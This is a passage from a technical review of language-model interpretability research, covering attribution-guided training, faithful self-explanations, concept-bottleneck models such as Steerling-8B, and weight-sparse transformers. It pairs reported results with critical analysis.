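On the development sets of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the student averaged 80.9 without a teacher, 81.6 with ordinary distillation and 83.4 with attributions added. The teacher averaged 84.1. The gain from adding attributions fell from 1.8 points to 1.0 on the test sets, perhaps because Wu and colleagues had tuned their settings on the development sets.

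Wu and colleagues' main results cover only task performance, so they don't show whether the student's explanations became more faithful. The attributions were also crude. To save computation, they used a single step of integrated gradients, which has the same weakness as input × gradient where the function is flat. They also ignored the sign of the scores, so the attribution term wouldn't penalize a student if "dull" raised an answer's score in the student but lowered it in the teacher.

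### Attribution targets for a small classifier

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports removal scores as well as accuracy. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) to recognize what a user wants from a short request. They set a target importance for each word and penalized the model when its own integrated-gradients scores differed from the targets:

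$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\beta\,\lVert a^{\text{target}}-a^{\text{model}}\rVert^2$$

The researchers combined three sets of word scores to make the targets. The first came from LIME, applied to the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the second from integrated gradients on an earlier RoBERTa. The third came from a procedure much like LIME's, but with all the possible intents listed in Llama's prompt. They added this third set because LIME often highlighted words that similar requests share. For example, "alarm" appears both in requests to set an alarm and in requests to check one, so a classifier trained to focus on it may confuse the two. Listing the intents should raise the scores of words that distinguish similar requests, such as "check".

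The table compares ordinary training with training on the combined targets. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are percentages of the model's original confidence. GPT-4o created the altered texts by adding keywords from a different intent or swapping them in.

| Dataset and training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered texts | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64, 5 examples per intent | 75.6 → 79.1 | 62.4 → 70.6 | 65.5 → 69.2 | 35.0 → 30.7 |
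| Banking77, 5 per intent | 74.0 → 78.6 | 53.8 → 58.1 | 67.1 → 74.0 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| Clinc150, 5 per intent | 88.0 → 89.7 | 71.7 → 74.7 | 65.4 → 70.6 | 30.9 → 25.5 |
| Banking77, all data | 92.6 → 93.5 | 70.3 → 85.0 | 56.7 → 68.2 | 35.9 → 24.0 |

Every figure improved. However, the researchers used the same attribution method to choose keywords for the altered texts and to produce part of the training targets, so the test on those texts may favor their model.

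Because the removal scores compare two different models, they can't show why RoBERTa improved. Training may have made it rely on fewer words, which would make it easier to explain, or it may only have changed how the model reacts to incomplete text. Training it on shuffled importance scores would be a useful control. If comprehensiveness rose as much, the gain would have little to do with which words had high target scores.

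The larger model seems to have mattered more for the removal scores than for accuracy. With five examples per intent on Banking77, targets from RoBERTa's own integrated gradients gave the highest accuracy (79.1%). With all the data, those targets raised comprehensiveness only to 61.8, while using the new Llama-based scores alone raised it to 68.0.

### Teaching a model to explain its own answers

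Training a model to write faithful self-explanations is harder because nobody has a set of true explanations to train it on. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a removal test to build explanations that were likely to be true. They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2.

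To explain why the model calls "The film was dull" negative, Doi and colleagues would blank out each word in turn and record how far the probability of "negative" falls. If blanking out "dull" lowers the probability most, they would use that word to write a target explanation in one of three styles. The model learns to name the word, to rewrite the sentence with the word blanked out, or to replace it with a word that should change the answer, such as "great". They trained a separate model for each style and task on 50,000 of these explanations, and mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training so that the model would keep its other skills.

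The model then classified the edited text in a new conversation, and an explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training.

| Model and style | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, naming a word | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
| 7B, blanking it out | 10.2% → 27.1% | 24.4% → 35.5% | 23.7% → 32.3% |
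| 7B, replacing it | 17.3% → 24.1% | 7.6% → 17.0% | 8.7% → 24.9% |
| 13B, naming a word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| 13B, blanking it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| 13B, replacing it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 cases. The average went from 17% to 29% for the smaller model and from 19% to 31% for the larger one, so both benefited about equally. When the models were trained on the correct labels instead, the averages fell to 13% and 16%, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gain.

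Removing one word often can't change the model's answer, so a score of 30% is better than it may look. On the tweets, which have only two possible labels, the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's original answer is also the one most likely to change that answer. When Doi and colleagues used that word as the explanation, the 7-billion-parameter model's answer changed for 34.2% of a sample of training tweets. No other choice of word could do much better on the untrained model. If the test tweets are similar and the trained model's answers are about as easy to change, training raised the score of the named words from about a third of the maximum to nearly 90% of it.

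That last condition may not hold on the other tasks. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one after training to name words. A model that has become less confident in its answers may change them more easily when any word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations. Comparing how often removing a random word changes the answer before and after training would test for this. The results for tweets are more convincing, because accuracy rose after training in all but one case. The 13-billion-parameter model's gain from replacing words in news stories is also more convincing, because accuracy barely changed.

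The gains carried over to other settings mainly for the naming style. When Doi and colleagues let the models name any number of words in a tweet, training raised faithfulness from 21.6% to 45.1% for the smaller model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the larger. Only the larger model improved at replacing words. The larger model, trained to name words in tweets, also gained 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics, compared with 11.5 on tweets. Training in the other two styles helped little on new tasks.

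Training in one style of explanation also tended to help with the others. After the larger model learned to name important words in tweets, it got better at blanking them out and replacing them, although some of these comparisons rest on fewer than 50 usable explanations. Its faithful explanations often named "not" or "hate" in tweets but "Iraq" or "Google" in news stories, so it didn't simply learn a list of emotional words.

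The experiment can't show whether the models learned something about themselves or only which words usually matter to any classifier. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on explanations built from the larger model's behavior would help distinguish these possibilities. If removing the words it named then changed its answers just as often, it would not have needed self-knowledge. For one-word explanations of short texts, a developer can skip the training and run the removal test directly. A 13-word tweet needs only 14 runs of the model, and the result is at least as faithful by this measure as the trained model's explanation.

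### Reading a prediction as a sum of concepts

A concept bottleneck makes part of the model's computation readable. The model first scores the input on a list of named concepts, such as "banking" or "contract law", and then predicts the answer from those scores. No list covers everything in ordinary text, so newer versions add unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, used this design in Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Near the end of the network, the model has a list of numbers *h* for each token position. The concept module splits *h* into three parts:

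$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, *û* is the same for 101,196 unknown ones, and *ε* is the remainder. The last step multiplies *h* by a vector *W_y* for each possible output token *y*, so the token's score splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat{k}\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat{u}\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Suppose the model gives "loan" a score of 9 after "The bank approved the". That score might split into 4 points from the concept "banking", 1 from other known concepts, 3 from unknown concepts and 1 from the remainder.

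The parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were badly chosen, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the explanation is good. The split also covers only the final step. It shows that "banking" added 4 points, but not how the 32 layers before that step identified the text as being about banking.

Training therefore has to make the concepts meaningful. An automatic system labeled passages of the training text with the known concepts, and the model learned to predict those labels. Two further penalties trained the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss without repeating them. For a sample of concepts, people who didn't know where the names came from rated the system's names 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50.

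### What the concepts cost

To measure the effect of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it. The models had about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module, and included both diffusion models and ordinary autoregressive ones, which predict the next token. The compute budgets listed for the concept models run from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although they describe the sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these, with no model in between and no autoregressive model at its scale.

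They conclude that concepts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale. As compute increased, the loss (the prediction error on new text) fell slightly faster in the models with concepts. In the autoregressive models, loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.070 with concepts and −0.060 without. For the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.072 with concepts and −0.053 without.

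Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept list stays the same size whatever the model's size, so it burdens the smallest models most. This doesn't mean that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

| Parameters without concepts | Parameters with concepts | Share in the concept module |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 83 million | 89% |
| 198 million | 319 million | 38% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 12% |
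| 5.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 5% |

The module takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B. A 200-million-parameter model would need a much shorter concept list to keep the overhead that low, and Madsen and colleagues did not test how a shorter list affects the explanations.

There is also no 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without concepts, so it is uncertain how much the concepts reduce performance at that size. Madsen and colleagues instead compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the others' average of 57.8%. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The six models date from 2023 to early 2025.

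The gap was wider after instruction tuning. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, while five of the same comparison models averaged 45.4%. The concepts, the smaller training budget and the tuning could all have contributed to the gap.

One experiment measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is made more readable. Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, forcing every prediction through the concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag was about 31%, compared with 36% when they kept the remainder. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They kept the remainder in Steerling.

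### How readability changes with scale

Madsen and colleagues used four measures of interpretability. Concept loss is the error in predicting which known concepts a passage contains. Independence loss measures the overlap between the known and unknown parts. Concept contribution is the share of the output score that comes from concepts, known or unknown, rather than from the remainder. Concept alignment is another language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well each known concept's name fits the output tokens that the concept makes more likely.

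The table gives the values for the diffusion models. The values for the smallest budget are approximate because they are calculated from the curves that Madsen and colleagues fitted to their small models.

| Measure | Smallest budget (10¹⁹ operations) | Steerling-8B (7.6 × 10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 15 | 1.55 |
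| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 2.8 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute, including for autoregressive models, so small models are less interpretable by these measures. When Madsen and colleagues separated the effects of parameters and training data, the two losses depended mostly on the number of parameters, while alignment depended mostly on the amount of text. A developer could therefore probably improve the alignment of a small model's concepts by training it for longer.

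More compute doesn't guarantee improvement either. During Steerling's main training run, independence loss rose sharply in the final third, and alignment peaked near 4 early on, then settled at 3.73. Changes to the training method then reduced independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86.

The predictions from small models are also less reliable than they seem, because they depend on which fit is used. Steerling's actual independence loss was 1.55. This is better than the 2.16 predicted by the fit to compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by the fit that used parameters and data separately, which matched the small models more closely.

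### Concept prediction or understanding?

Concept loss only measures how well the model predicts labels, which it was trained to do. Steerling's loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret even as a measure of prediction, because a model that gave every concept the same low probability would score about 0.0027 if a typical passage contained ten of the 33,732 concepts.

Concept contribution can also be high when the known concepts explain little, because it counts the unknown concepts, which have no names. It also adds up the absolute values of the parts. For example, if the known concepts add 6 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, contribution is (6 + 5) / (6 + 5 + 1) ≈ 0.92, even though the remainder is half of the total score of 2.

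Independence loss has a similar weakness, because it depends on the size of the numbers in the known and unknown parts as well as on how closely the parts are related. If all those numbers were halved and the parts stayed equally related, the loss would fall by a factor of 16. Part of its improvement with scale could therefore come from smaller numbers.

Alignment comes closest to measuring meaning, since no part of the main training directly matched concepts to suitable output tokens. It shows that a concept called "academic publishers" tends to favor words like "Wiley" and "ISBN", but not that the model used the concept for the right reasons in a particular sentence.

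Steering gives better evidence that the concepts affect what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the model's internal numbers and had another language model rate the text. The target concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, compared with 0.91 when they asked for the concept in the prompt. But text quality was lower with steering (0.97) than with the prompt (1.59), and about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they were steered. A further round of training, which included short phases of practice with steering, raised presence to 1.25 and quality to 1.06. In a smaller experiment that compared training with and without this practice, the practice raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but presence only from 1.21 to 1.24.

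None of these tests shows whether the concepts help people understand the model. A direct test would give people the top concepts behind one answer and ask them to predict the model's answer in a similar case. Mayne and colleagues did this for written explanations, but with language models as the predictors. Testing concepts this way at several model sizes would show whether larger models, which score higher on the four measures, are also easier to understand.

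### Transformers with few connections

Another way to make a model readable is to limit how many connections it has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. Unlike ordinary pruning, this happens during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

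Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Size here means the number of nonzero connections, so an ordinary model's circuit would count as larger even if it had the same number of neurons, though fewer connections still leave a researcher less to work through.

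The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

An explanation of another circuit correctly predicted a mistake the model would make. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested long lists, and the model made this error. Ordinary models of similar ability did too. A correct prediction about new inputs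 is stronger evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

The three circuits worked out by hand were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. If parameters and training data grow together, compute rises with roughly the square of model size, so the compute for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model would train a sparse model only as capable as an ordinary one with 200 to 700 million parameters.

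Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models.

They therefore also trained a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary 4-layer model, along with maps between the two models' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change for colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These two examples are preliminary, but the approach could let developers keep an efficient model and study it through a readable copy.

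*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. The two models trained on stories give the fairer comparison, because Pythia also differs in its training data. An interpretable weight is still only a small part of an explanation, because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.
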